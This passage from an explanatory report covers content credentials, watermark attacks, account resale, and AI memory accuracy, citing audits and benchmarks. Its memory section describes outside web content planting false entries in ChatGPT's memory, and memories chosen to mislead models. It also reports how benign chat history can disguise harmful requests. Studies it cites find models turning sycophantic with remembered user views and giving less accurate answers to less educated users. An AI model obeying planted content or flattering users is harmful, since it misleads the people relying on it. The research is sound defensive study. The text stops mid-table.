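It could produce something close, however. If a designer opens an AI-generated picture that has lost its manifest, the program can record that it opened a file of unknown provenance and then list the designer's edits. C2PA doesn't require the program to look for a watermark first. The reader would at least see that the origin was unknown, which the validator in the experiment didn't show.

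Common tools have become harder to misuse by accident, though a person who wants to deceive can still choose another tool. In samples from a talk by Bray (2025), ChatGPT labels its pictures as the output of a trained model, and a Pixel 10 gives photographs made without generative AI a separate source type. In 2026, the Content Authenticity Initiative changed its signing tool to add the "opened" entry and the source file by default.

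Nemecek and colleagues knew of no working service that compared the two kinds of record when they wrote. FutureFive's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (May 2026) reported that Google was adding credential checks to the Gemini app, which could already look for Google's own watermark. Users will then have both results in one place, but this will help with a contradiction between them only if the app flags it or the user notices it.

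### Real pictures that look synthetic

Someone who wants the public to ignore an authentic photograph can try to make it look synthetic. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that do this or that make synthetic content appear authentic, which is the more usual aim of forgery. These attacks can exploit how people read a label as well as weaknesses in the technology.

A label for any use of AI is easy to exploit, because a photograph with one retouched corner gets the same label as a wholly invented scene. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 genuine photographs, 150 of them with a small AI edit, and 100 generated pictures. If it puts the same label on all 250 edited or generated pictures, 60% of the labelled pictures show real events. A government embarrassed by a photograph of a flood could take a slightly retouched copy, with a truthful record of the edit, and cite its label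 as evidence that the picture is fake.

Young and colleagues recommend that validators show where a picture was edited, with thumbnails of the earlier versions where possible. Readers could then see that the retouched corner was not near the people on the roof. This works only if platforms keep those details and readers look at them.

A joint check may give attackers another way to discredit real pictures. Nemecek and colleagues mention research in which attackers both removed and transplanted watermarks. If someone put an AI watermark on a genuine signed photograph, the joint check would show a contradiction and the photographer would look like the forger. Jia and colleagues treat disagreement between the records as a concrete reason to investigate, which is safer than treating it as proof of forgery.

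Other signs of AI generation have similar weaknesses. TV Technology's *Deepfakes Vulnerable to AI Fingerprint Hacks, Study Finds* describes University of Edinburgh tests of 14 methods that identify a generator from the traces it leaves in its pictures. The tests covered 12 generators. Attackers who knew how a generator worked could often remove its traces more than 80% of the time, and simple attacks without that knowledge succeeded just over half the time. Making a picture seem to come from a different generator was harder, but half of the generators were vulnerable. An attacker could therefore blame a company for a harmful picture its system never made.

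Attackers can also use a public detector's results to improve a fake. Young and colleagues want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before companies open their watermark detectors to everyone. But California's law requires AI providers to offer a public detection tool.

### Credentials that never arrive

Removing a credential takes much less skill than forging one. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip credentials. Most people who remove one this way probably don't know they have, so a missing credential is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

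Some files never had a credential. Rijsbosch and colleagues, cited by Nemecek and colleagues, found that only 38% of the AI image generators they audited had adequate watermarking, and 18% used labelling standards like C2PA's.

Stripping also makes a missing credential weaker evidence that a picture is fake. In the earlier example, where photographers signed 90% of genuine pictures, a missing credential multiplied the odds of a fake by ten. If platforms remove 80% of the credentials, only 18% of genuine pictures still have one when they reach the viewer, and a missing credential multiplies the odds by only 1/0.82, or about 1.2.

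Services that display credentials can't restore ones that have been removed. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, reports that users of Google's messaging app can now view a picture's recorded history. If the file has no credential, they get no information. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, argue that people will always be able to remove an AI disclosure from metadata, so an effective system would have to treat a missing disclosure as suspicious. For that, nearly every file, synthetic or not, would need to carry credentials, and platforms would need to preserve them.

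Susser and colleagues would rather use watermarks to measure how much synthetic material a platform contains, as epidemiologists test wastewater instead of each resident. If a music service finds watermarks in 12% of new songs and knows that 60% of watermarks survive uploading, it can estimate that 20% of the songs came from generators that add them. This estimate can be useful even though many watermarks are lost, but a listener can't use it to find out whether a particular song came from one of those generators.

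### Verified accounts in other hands

An identity check can fail at the start, if someone passes it with a false face or document, or later, if someone else takes over a real person's account.

Nemecek and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Nightingale and Farid that people can't distinguish AI-generated faces from real ones. Having an employee compare a selfie with a passport photo by eye is therefore a weak safeguard. The finding doesn't show how often false applicants pass a full remote check, which can also examine the document and the applicant's device.

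Even a few successful frauds can cancel the benefit of an access tier. In the first section's example, helping only credential holders did less harm than refusing everyone when 2 unauthorised people held a credential. If 6 more people bought or borrowed accounts, bringing the total to 8, the tier would do more harm than refusing everyone.

Someone who buys an account also gets its history. In the earlier example, a long, clean record reduced the malicious share of requests to about 1.7%, because only 30% of malicious users had one. If trade in old accounts raised that 30% to 60%, the malicious share would be about 3.4%. The provider would still see a real name and months of innocent requests, but both would be the seller's.

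The owner of a hardware key can still lend it or sell it with the account, but the key makes the owner's excuses less believable if the provider traces an attack to the account. That should worry a bank's security engineer, though probably not someone who enrolled only to sell the account. Providers could ask for a new selfie before unusually dangerous requests, which would stop most buyers unless the seller helped each time.

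### Entries planted in memory

An AI system's memory of a user is usually unsigned. The model receives web pages, documents and emails as text, just as it receives the user's messages. In 2024, Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, showed that outside content could make ChatGPT save false entries about its user. OpenAI has since rebuilt ChatGPT's memory, so his demonstration doesn't show how large the risk is now.

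A misleading web page normally affects one answer, but an entry it plants in memory can affect answers months later, after the user has forgotten the page. For the woman in recovery from anorexia, a false note that her doctor had approved fasting could make a dangerous request look safe. It might also make the true entry about her illness look out of date.

She could delete the note if she found it. Finding it is easier when the product shows every entry, as Claude's does, than when it shows a summary that may omit details. Even in a full list, the note can look just like a mistake by the model. Recording the source of each entry would help her see that the doctor's approval came from a web page she had visited, not from anything she had typed.

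### What engineering can repair

Most of these failures have a technical remedy, but something remains after each one.

| Failure | Possible repair | What the repair leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Validators accept revoked certificates | Make the check compulsory | Forgeries that nobody has discovered yet |
| People can replace timestamps | Bind the time to the signed content | Old scenes that someone presents as new |
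| A camera signs a substituted picture | Sign inside the sensor | Staged scenes and photographs of screens |
| A manifest omits an AI origin | Compare it with the watermark | Generated pictures without a watermark |
| Platforms remove manifests | Keep the manifest or add a new one | Trust in the platform when it signs the new version |
| A verified account changes hands | Check the person again | An owner who makes requests for somebody else |
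| Outside content plants a memory | Save only what the user confirms | False statements by the user |

Some repairs are much harder to make than others. Developers can change a validator's default setting in an update, but signing inside the sensor would require manufacturers to redesign their sensors. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) describes a chip from ETH Zurich that signs the data before they reach the camera's main processor, where C2PA cameras add their signatures. This prevents an attacker from substituting another picture before the signature is added. Gregory's *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Apple announced a similar feature for the iPhone 18 Pro, which signs photos at the moment of capture.

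None of these records is foolproof. A camera's record can prove what light reached the sensor, but not whether that light came from a flood or from a good picture of one on a screen.

Several items in the last column are lies by people who are entitled to use the key or account: the photographer who stages a scene, the verified engineer who passes on requests for a friend, the user who invents a doctor's approval. A stronger signature won't expose these lies, because the signature is already genuine. The prospect of being found out and held responsible discourages such lies. C2PA's trust list does little to hold liars responsible, since it covers the authorities that certify cameras and software. A photographer who lies about a picture from a secure camera can keep signing with it, and if she hasn't added her name, viewers of her next picture won't know that she lied about the last one.

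## How accurately AI memory records a user's history

In January 2025, a woman tells a chatbot that she has started work as a bookkeeper at Harlow's, a building firm. In July she writes that she has resigned because the director wanted her to backdate invoices, and that her brother has just lost his warehouse job for missing shifts. A year later she asks, "Harlow's has offered me the job of finance manager. Should I take it?"

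A friend who remembered the July conversation would ask whether the same director still runs the firm, because a finance manager might have to approve the kind of invoice she refused to write. Her reason for leaving removes much of the case for going back. The chatbot can give the same advice only if its memory includes that reason.

Fidelity is how accurately and completely a record represents its subject. For a memory of a user, it involves three separate standards. An entry is faithful if it follows from what the user said, and true if it describes the user correctly. The memory as a whole is complete enough if it contains the facts needed to answer the current question.

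A memory can meet one standard and fail another. If the bookkeeper left after a quarrel and invented the story about the invoices, "resigned over backdated invoices" would be faithful but false. A memory containing only "worked at Harlow's from January to July 2025" would be faithful, true and complete enough for updating her CV, but of little help with the job offer. No single score can measure completeness, because it depends on the question.

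### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's saved memories with the conversations that produced them. The privacy section's figures on unrequested entries and health information come from this analysis. The researchers recruited 80 regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who obtained copies of their ChatGPT data under European privacy law and donated them. The files show when ChatGPT wrote to its memory, so the researchers could trace each of the 2,050 entries, which came from 65 of the 80 donors, to the message that triggered it.

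The researchers searched users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory" to decide which memory entries users had requested. They linked only 84 entries to such phrases and counted the other 96% as unrequested. The phrases they list are all English, but 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests.

The researchers gave GPT-4o the legal definitions of personal data and had it label every entry, and it found personal data in 28% of them. This figure is a rough estimate, because when two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time.

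GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of the entries, using seven categories of mental state such as beliefs, emotions and desires. It agreed with the human annotators 93% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems because some of the categories are rare. Intentions, for example, appear in only about 8% of all entries, so a labeller that never found one would still be right about intentions in roughly 92% of entries. The psychological label is also broad, since almost three-quarters of the entries that received it express a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences.

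The paper's best-known figure, that 84% of the memories are grounded in what the user said, is an average of word overlap. For each entry, the researchers calculated what share of its words also appeared in the user's history. Suppose a user writes, "I'm not looking for a new job," and the system saves "User is looking for a new job." Five of the entry's seven words appear in the message, and "is" almost certainly appears elsewhere in the history. The entry would then score 6 out of 7, or 86%, though it means the opposite of what the user said.

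The history also included memories that ChatGPT had saved earlier, so a mistaken memory could make a later mistake look well grounded. The overlap fell to 63% when the researchers compared entries only with the user's messages in the same conversation, and to 47% when they used only the message that triggered the entry.

A second test is better evidence of faithfulness. GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's history and classified 77% as stated by the user, either directly or in other words, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with about 94%. Some entries scored badly only because they came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o didn't have access to. Others were guesses by ChatGPT, such as "User likes Nirvana," which it saved after a user asked for "bands like Nirvana."

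That guess is probably true, even though the user never said it. But a faithful entry can be false if the user was lying, joking or mistaken. The researchers had the conversations but no independent evidence about the donors' lives, so neither the 84% nor the 77% measures whether the entries are true.

Neither figure measures how complete the memory is, because the audit began with the entries that ChatGPT had saved. About 9% of the 22,971 messages in the audited conversations triggered an entry. Most of the others probably contained nothing worth saving, but the audit doesn't show how many contained something like the bookkeeper's reason for leaving. It also excludes the broader summaries that ChatGPT now compiles from past chats.

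Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined a larger donated set of 12,112 entries from 766 people, including users in India, Brazil and Pakistan. Even fewer of these entries, only 0.6%, showed signs of requests. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user liked to work. This is compatible with the finding that half of a similar set had psychological content, if preferences count as psychological.

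GPT-5 did Garimella's labelling in a few hours for less than $10, and nobody measured how often human annotators would agree with its labels. Garimella calls the work a first pass. GPT-5 also labelled whether users had stated each fact or ChatGPT had inferred it, and looked for contradictions within each person's memory. Those results would be the most useful for judging how accurate the memories are, but the post doesn't include them.

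### Four errors about one job

Both audits describe what a memory contains, but the effect of an error depends on what the user later asks. The table shows how four errors could change the answer to the bookkeeper's question.

| Error | What the memory says in July 2026 | Likely advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bookkeeper at Harlow's, January to July 2025; resigned because the director asked her to backdate invoices | Find out whether the director is still there and who would approve the accounts |
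| Omission | Bookkeeper at Harlow's, January to July 2025 | Accept, because she knows the firm, and negotiate the salary |
| Stale entry | Works at Harlow's as a bookkeeper | Treat the offer as a promotion and mention her 18 months of service |
| False merger | Lost her job at Harlow's for missing shifts | Reassure the firm about her attendance |
| Unsupported inference | Finds pressure at work difficult | Turn down such a senior job |

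The false merger happens when the system reads the July message and attributes the brother's dismissal to his sister. The unsupported inference can arise from the same message, if the system takes her resignation as a sign of stress. The stale entry remains because the system saved the job in January but didn't update the entry in July. An omission can happen when the system saves, rewrites or retrieves entries.

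She would probably notice the stale entry and the false merger, because the advice would mention service she doesn't have or absences that never happened. The other two errors are harder to spot. "You know the firm, so negotiate hard" is sensible advice for most people in her position, so she couldn't tell from it that the invoices are missing from the chatbot's memory.

### Testing each stage separately

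Chen and colleagues designed HaluMem to show where errors like these arise. They used language models to invent 20 people whose jobs, health and tastes change over the years, and to write each person's conversations with an assistant. Because the researchers had created these lives, they had a list of the 14,948 facts that came up. Annotators reviewed more than half of the conversations and judged 95.7% of the items they checked to be correct.

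The extraction test measures how many of the facts a system saves and how accurate its entries are. It also includes distractors, false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms, such as the wrong name for a friend. A reliable system would not save them. The updating test checks whether the system revises an entry correctly when a fact changes. In the question-answering test, GPT-4o answers 3,467 questions using the entries the system retrieves. GPT-4o also marks all three tests.

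These are the results on the shorter of HaluMem's two sets of conversations, in per cent:

| System | Facts saved | Accuracy of saved entries | Distractors ignored | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 |
| Zep | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 55.7 | 24.5 | 75.2 | 54.7 |
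| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 |

Missed updates are a serious problem for anyone whose circumstances change. Five of the six systems missed more than half of the updates, so a record such as "works at Harlow's" can remain after the user resigns. The systems made few wrong updates, at most about 1%, but Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as reassuring. A system that never saved the old fact has nothing to update, so there were few cases in which a wrong update was possible.

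MemOS saved the most facts but also the most distractors, while Memobase ignored most distractors but saved little overall. Memobase still answered 35% of the questions correctly. One reason may be that 24% of the questions (828) ask about details the user never gave, and a system with an almost empty memory can get these right by answering that it has no record of them. A test that scored only the answers would make Memobase's memory look better than it is.

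In the longer set, the researchers added irrelevant material, such as mathematics problems, until each user's history reached about a million tokens. The share of facts that Mem0 saved fell from 43% to 3%. The share that MemOS saved rose to 82%, but it ignored only 29% of the distractors.

Several of the researchers who created HaluMem also helped build MemOS, the system that did best. The test is public, so others can run it. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, report that their own system, MOSAIC, saved 84% of the facts in the shorter set and supported correct answers to 73% of the questions, although MemOS handled updates better. They copied the other systems' scores from the HaluMem paper and ran MOSAIC on a different language model, so some of its lead may come from the model.

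Both papers mainly compare memory systems that developers can add to their own applications. Their HaluMem tests don't include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so the bookkeeper can't use the table to judge how much to trust the memory she uses.

### Errors that build up over time

A memory system must repeatedly decide what to add, change or delete, and each decision can damage what it already holds. In *TRUSTMEM*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) studied this process, which they call consolidation. They checked individual updates for omission, corruption (distorting a fact) and hallucination (adding something that neither the new text nor the old memory supports).

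TrustMem, a memory system built at Samsung, omitted important information in 8.08% of updates, corrupted a fact in 0.14% and hallucinated in 0.01%. The reported improvements imply that the best rates among rival systems were about 13.5%, 0.7% and 0.02% respectively. Even rare errors accumulate. If each update independently has a 0.14% chance of corrupting a fact, the chance of at least one corruption in 1,000 updates is about 75%.

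These rates may not apply to facts about people's lives, because most of the test material was encyclopaedia passages, medical abstracts, books and labelled questions. The researchers also tested TrustMem on HaluMem, where it saved 57% of the facts. They describe its extraction score as the best so far, but their comparison leaves out MemOS, which saved 74% in Chen and colleagues' results.

In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) examined what happens as a history grows. Like Chen and colleagues, Spencer invented the users' lives before generating their conversations and emails, and gave each fact the dates between which it was true. Six of these users had nine-week histories, with questions after weeks three, six and nine.

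One design kept the memory to a fixed size by discarding lower-priority entries, and another kept everything as a network of linked facts. After three weeks, the fixed-size design answered 81.2% of the questions correctly and the network 75.9%. By week nine, the fixed-size design scored 78.4% and the network 90.4%. Because the fixed-size design had discarded old entries, its score on questions about the earliest events fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, while the network's rose to 100%.

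So a three-week trial would have favoured the design that did worse later. A year after resigning, the bookkeeper needs the kind of old detail that the fixed-size memory tended to lose. Nine weeks is still short compared with the years some people have used a chatbot, and six invented users are a small sample.

Spencer is not neutral about which design is best, having released Veracium, a free memory library that combines the network with a curated summary. That combination scored 93.2% at week nine, compared with 88.9% when the model was given the whole transcript. When a second AI model marked the answers, however, the transcript scored slightly higher. Neither approach was clearly more accurate, although the model read about half as much text per question with the combined design.

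The better of two methods for writing memories still lost or distorted about 15% of the facts. Questions about badly recorded facts failed 24% of the time, compared with about 2% for properly recorded facts. In one case, the system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, then overwrote it when the user caught a cold. About 94% of the combined design's wrong answers were specific false statements rather than statements that the answer was unknown, so a user would have had little warning of the errors.

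One of Spencer's results suggests a remedy for stale entries. When a fact changed, the system could keep the old value in the sentence that replaced it, as in "left Harlow's in July 2025, where she had been a bookkeeper". With entries like this, the model correctly answered 79 of 81 questions about the past, compared with 72 when the system stored the old and new values as separate linked facts.

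### What the conversation does not reveal

In tests with invented users, a faithful record of the conversations is normally also true, because the users tell the truth about their scripted lives. Spencer's software checked that every planted fact appeared in the text. Real users leave things out, so even a perfect record of their conversations can lack a fact that might change the advice. The bookkeeper, for example, might never mention that she is six months behind with her rent. These tests can't detect such omissions, because they check memory only against facts the users mention.

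A chatbot can also misidentify whom a message is about. If the bookkeeper asks how to word her brother's appeal against his dismissal, the system could treat her as the one appealing. Garimella found that 5.8% of entries contained identifying details about people other than the user. That count doesn't measure how often ChatGPT attributes someone else's facts to the user, because an entry wrongly saying that the bookkeeper had lost her job for missing shifts would look like an ordinary fact about her.

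Memory entries can also present fiction as fact. In one of Dash and colleagues' examples, a user asks ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to something more interesting than travel writer. The resulting entry says the person's occupation "has been changed" to creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The person seems to be a character in a story, but the entry doesn't say so, and a model reading it later might take the character for a friend of the user. Another entry says that the user has removed the Senate's power to dissolve the House "in their model", which would be absurd without the last three words.

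Yang and colleagues give a more extreme case. A memory system read a list of sample commands, including ones to add an email address to the user's contacts and to check Shell's share price. It recorded that the user had done both on a particular date, and added that the user had a friend called John.

Memory is even harder to keep accurate when people share an account. Suppose a couple use one account, and he says he is vegetarian while she asks for steak recipes. The system might save contradictory entries or record that "the user" is no longer vegetarian. Each entry could accurately reflect something the account holder appeared to say, but the combined record would describe neither person. None of these studies measures how often this happens.

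Memory systems could reduce these errors by recording whom each fact concerns, who said it and whether it came from a story. Spencer's network already stores other people's claims with the names of the people who made them. But the system still has to recognise when a second person is typing or a question is for someone else, and sometimes the easiest solution is to ask the user whether the question is for them.

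### Whether users can correct the record

People in Garimella's data had about 16 entries each on average, and people in Dash and colleagues' audit had about 32, not counting those with none. Most people could read a list of that length in a few minutes. If the bookkeeper's chatbot shows her the full list, she can delete "works at Harlow's" herself. An omission is much harder to find, because she would have to remember what she said a year ago and notice that it's missing.

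She could instead tell the chatbot in conversation that she left, but editing the entry directly is safer. A correction in conversation relies on the system updating its memory, and even the best system in Chen and colleagues' tests succeeded at updating only 62% of the time. She also can't expect the system to notice the conflict and ask her about it. Zhao and colleagues planted 50 errors in medical guidelines on high blood pressure to test how many each memory system would detect. The best existing systems detected 14%, and MOSAIC detected 66%. Medical guidelines are very different from a person's life, and the existing systems again ran on a different language model from MOSAIC, but the result gives little reason to rely on automatic checks.

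Users who read the list may still misjudge some entries. One memory in Dash and colleagues' audit records that the user "has expressed a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life". Most people could agree that this describes them. Psychologists call the tendency to accept vague, often flattering descriptions as especially true of oneself, even when everyone else has received the same one, the Barnum effect.

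A better test would mix a user's entries with a stranger's and ask the user which ones fit. Suppose people accept 90% of the vague entries about themselves but also 75% of those about a stranger. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that an entry belongs to the user by only 1.2. If they accept 95% of specific entries about themselves, such as "left Harlow's in July 2025", and 1% of a stranger's, it multiplies the odds by 95. Users' approval is therefore much better evidence for dates, jobs and allergies than for statements about character.

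Users may also want to remove entries that are true but unflattering. The man who had promised his wife he would stop gambling can delete the promise from the chatbot's memory just before he asks about poker sites. He should probably be free to do so, since the record is about him. But the system can't distinguish correcting a mistake from removing an unwelcome reminder.

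## Whether AI systems judge better with more context

Suppose the bookkeeper's chatbot has an accurate record of her job, the date she left and the backdated invoices, and the model receives all of it as input when she asks about the new offer. The extra information ought to help, because it can't raise the lowest achievable loss.

But a chatbot uses whatever rule its training produced, which is rarely the best one, so more context can increase its loss. The model may give the record too much weight. It may also use the record to stereotype the person, answering as it was trained to answer people of that kind. Experiments have found gains from added context, but also both of these failures.

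### Safer answers from a fuller profile

The clearest evidence that more context improves judgement comes from PENGUIN, a benchmark described in *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It has 14,000 scenarios, half taken from Reddit posts and half generated by a model. They cover seven areas of life, such as health, money and relationships. Each scenario pairs a question with a profile of up to ten facts about the person asking, including their age, job, mental health and current emotion. In one scenario, a person asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love.

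Six models answered with and without the user's profile. GPT-4o, which had the full profile in both cases, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user's circumstances. The average score was 2.79 without the profile and 4.00 with it, and every model scored higher with it.

Part of this gain is built into the measure, because a model can't fit its answer to circumstances it doesn't know. But this can't plausibly explain the whole gain. The average of the three scores rose by 1.21, so the score for fit alone would have had to rise by 3.63, on a scale with only four points between top and bottom. GPT-4o did the scoring and was also one of the six models tested, though its scores correlated at 0.92 with human annotators' scores on 350 cases. A bigger reservation is that all six models are now old and most were small.

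Some facts helped much more than others. When Wu and colleagues gave the models one fact at a time, the user's emotion and mental health improved the answers most. But when they allowed three facts per person, choosing the same three for everyone (emotion, mental health and history of self-harm) gave only moderate results, because different people's questions depended on different facts.

A model can also have the right profile and fail to use it. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) found that models gave answers that were unsafe for a particular user even when they had been told who that user was. Prompting them to reason in steps before answering helped.

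### What users would volunteer

A stored profile adds little if people mention the important facts when they ask. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues came close to testing this in *Safe for Whom?* (2025).

Researchers first had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions on health and money with no information about the person asking. Another OpenAI model, o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular person described in a profile. Professionals in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles. Answers that scored about 5 for a generic user scored about 3 for highly vulnerable people, such as someone who is chronically ill, in debt and isolated, and 5 or 6 for people with few vulnerabilities. This shows how much a generic answer can miss, but it doesn't test whether a model would do better if it had the profile.

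The researchers then added one, three or five facts to each question. For each theme, 100 regular chatbot users ranked facts by how likely they would be to mention them, and ten professionals ranked facts by how much they mattered for safe advice. Adding facts raised the score for highly vulnerable people from 3 to almost 4, which closed about half of the gap. The choice of ranking made no significant difference. On average, the top five facts in the two rankings had 4.5 in common for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones.

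So people seem to have a good idea of what is relevant. But they were only saying what they would disclose, and the privacy section gave reasons to expect them to disclose less when a company keeps a record. Also, nobody compared o3's ratings with those of human experts.

The study also doesn't show how much a full profile would have added. The models never received more than five of the 14 facts in each profile, so the remaining gap could be due to the missing facts or to a failure to use the ones they had. PENGUIN's models did receive full profiles, but the questions, models and rating scales were different, so the difference between the two studies' results doesn't measure the effect of the missing facts.

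A system can also ask users for context. Wu and colleagues built one that requests facts one at a time until it judges that it has enough to answer safely. It raised the average score from 2.86 to 3.77 with 2.7 questions per user, about three-quarters of the gain from a full profile in their main test. However, the "users" were profiles, and a real person, such as the woman who wants to fast, might lie or refuse to answer when asked about self-harm.

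### Agreement with a remembered user

Sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy to agree with the user. Memory might increase it, because a record of what users think of themselves gives the model more to agree with.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on Reddit posts in which the Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a version of "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

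The table gives the share of sycophantic replies when the model had only the dilemma, and the estimated change in percentage points when it also had a student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them.

| Model | Dilemma only | With the conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
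| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

GPT-5.1's results show that the effect isn't inevitable. Knowledge of the user also doesn't explain all of it. Gemini's rate rose by 9 points and Llama's by 15 when the added text was a set of generated conversations unrelated to any student. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may have mattered more than the facts in the profiles.

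Accurate knowledge did matter in a second test, in which two of the models explained policies on subjects such as taxes and immigration, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics. Access to the conversations made no significant difference on average, but when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations came closer to the student's views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. An explanation that depends on the reader's politics is of little use to someone who wants to know what a tax policy does, though some people would call it good personalisation.

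*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on questions with agreed answers. The team, from the AI company Writer, generated conversations in which a user defends a mistaken view about science, medicine or morals. The model later answered a question on the same point with no other context, with the whole conversation, or with entries extracted from it by Mem0, MemOS or Zep, three of the memory systems in the previous section's table.

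On moral questions with two possible answers, GPT-5.2 was right 94.8% of the time with no context and 89.7% with the whole conversation. Its accuracy fell to 78.6% with memory entries from Zep, 62.3% with MemOS's and 55.7% with Mem0's, where guessing would score about 50%. Its accuracy on science and medicine fell much less, from 87.9% to 85.7% at worst. Other models also did worse on the moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one 1.6% of the time with the whole conversation and 40.2% with Mem0's entries.

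Extraction causes most of the damage. An entry such as "user believes it is fine to read a partner's messages" keeps the user's opinion but drops the chatbot's objection to it. The entry accurately describes the user, but the model wrongly treats the user's opinion as evidence about the moral question. When the user in the conversation accepted the chatbot's correction, the rate of switching with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

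Bensal and colleagues also tried three remedies on Mem0:

- A warning that memories might contain misconceptions cut the switching rate from 41.0% to 26.5%, but slightly worsened recall on a separate memory test.
- Including the chatbot's side of the conversation in the extraction cut it to 20.3%. The entries often attributed the chatbot's objection to the user, though, which would be a bad basis for personal advice.
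- Replacing the entries with a summary of what both sides said cut it to 12.8%, with slightly better recall than before.

Memory can also correct a model. When the user's earlier view was right, Mem0's entries turned about 87% of the model's wrong moral answers into right ones. But a good model has few wrong answers to correct. GPT-5.2 answers 948 of 1,000 moral questions correctly on its own. Mem0 would make about 391 of those answers wrong if every user held the wrong view, and would correct about 45 of the other 52 if every user held the right view, assuming the 87% rate applies to GPT-5.2. On these figures, memory does more harm than good when more than about one user in ten is wrong.

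The researchers planted the mistakes, so the results show how a model responds to a mistaken user but not how often users are mistaken. The paper is a preprint and, like HaluMem, doesn't cover the memory in ChatGPT or Claude.

### Memories that don't bear on the question

An assistant can also fail by using facts that are true but irrelevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) divides a user's memories into those that an assistant should ignore, those that may support an answer and those that should dominate it. A user's taste for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a weather forecast but might help with ordering dinner. A user's vegetarianism should decide the order. A model therefore can't learn one fixed weight for each memory. For example, the bookkeeper's reason for leaving Harlow's should dominate the answer about the job offer and have no effect on a recipe.

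Memory systems make this harder by retrieving too much. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that these systems return entries even when none is relevant, probably because their designers worry more about missing a relevant entry than about returning an irrelevant one. The models then focus too much on those entries, sometimes at the expense of the question itself. Memories chosen to mislead the models worked even on closed commercial ones.

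Remembered conversations can make a harmful request look harmless. Suppose someone chats about gardening for two months and then asks which common plants could poison a person without leaving a trace. A model with no memory would probably respond cautiously, but one with the earlier chats in its input might treat this as another gardening question. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem, which surrounds harmful requests with harmless personal history and words some of them to suit the user's background. The study argues that models can then infer the user's intent from the history instead of from the request.

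A long, innocent account history is very weak evidence about a request that doesn't fit it, which counts against the access section's case for using account history.

### Worse answers for less educated users

In the experiments so far, the added facts were at least sometimes relevant. A person's schooling has no bearing on whether a scientific claim is true, but *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that every model it tested was less accurate to some degree for users with less education or weaker English. Accuracy fell most for people with both disadvantages. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users.

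Such a description can make the answer worse even when it is accurate. The study suggests that one cause is training models on human preferences, which may inadvertently reward less accurate answers to less educated people. The model would then be using education to predict which answer will please, although education doesn't affect which answer is correct.

Deleting education from the profile would remove the stereotype, but it would also remove useful information. Kempermann and colleagues, for example, told the professionals who wrote their profiles to consider low technical literacy when deciding how vulnerable a person was. A person's education should change how an adviser explains something, but not the facts the adviser gives. A good adviser might explain a loan more slowly to someone who left school at 15, while quoting them the same interest rate. The models studied were from 2024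 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a developer who adds profiles to a product would be unwise to assume so.

### The cost of trusting a credential too much

An AI system can also overtrust a credential. Overtrust made no difference in the example of 1,000 requests. The requests all had the same wording and only 2 of the 762 credential holders were dishonest, so the best policy was already to help every holder.

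Now suppose the requests name their targets, and 20 of the 760 honest testers who hold a credential name another company's server. Like the bank's security engineer who asked about a supplier's server, these testers have genuine credentials, but helping each of them still does 100 units of harm because nobody has authorised the attack. A careful model would refuse these 20 and help the other credential holders.

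| How the model treats requests | Legitimate requests refused | Unauthorised requests helped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
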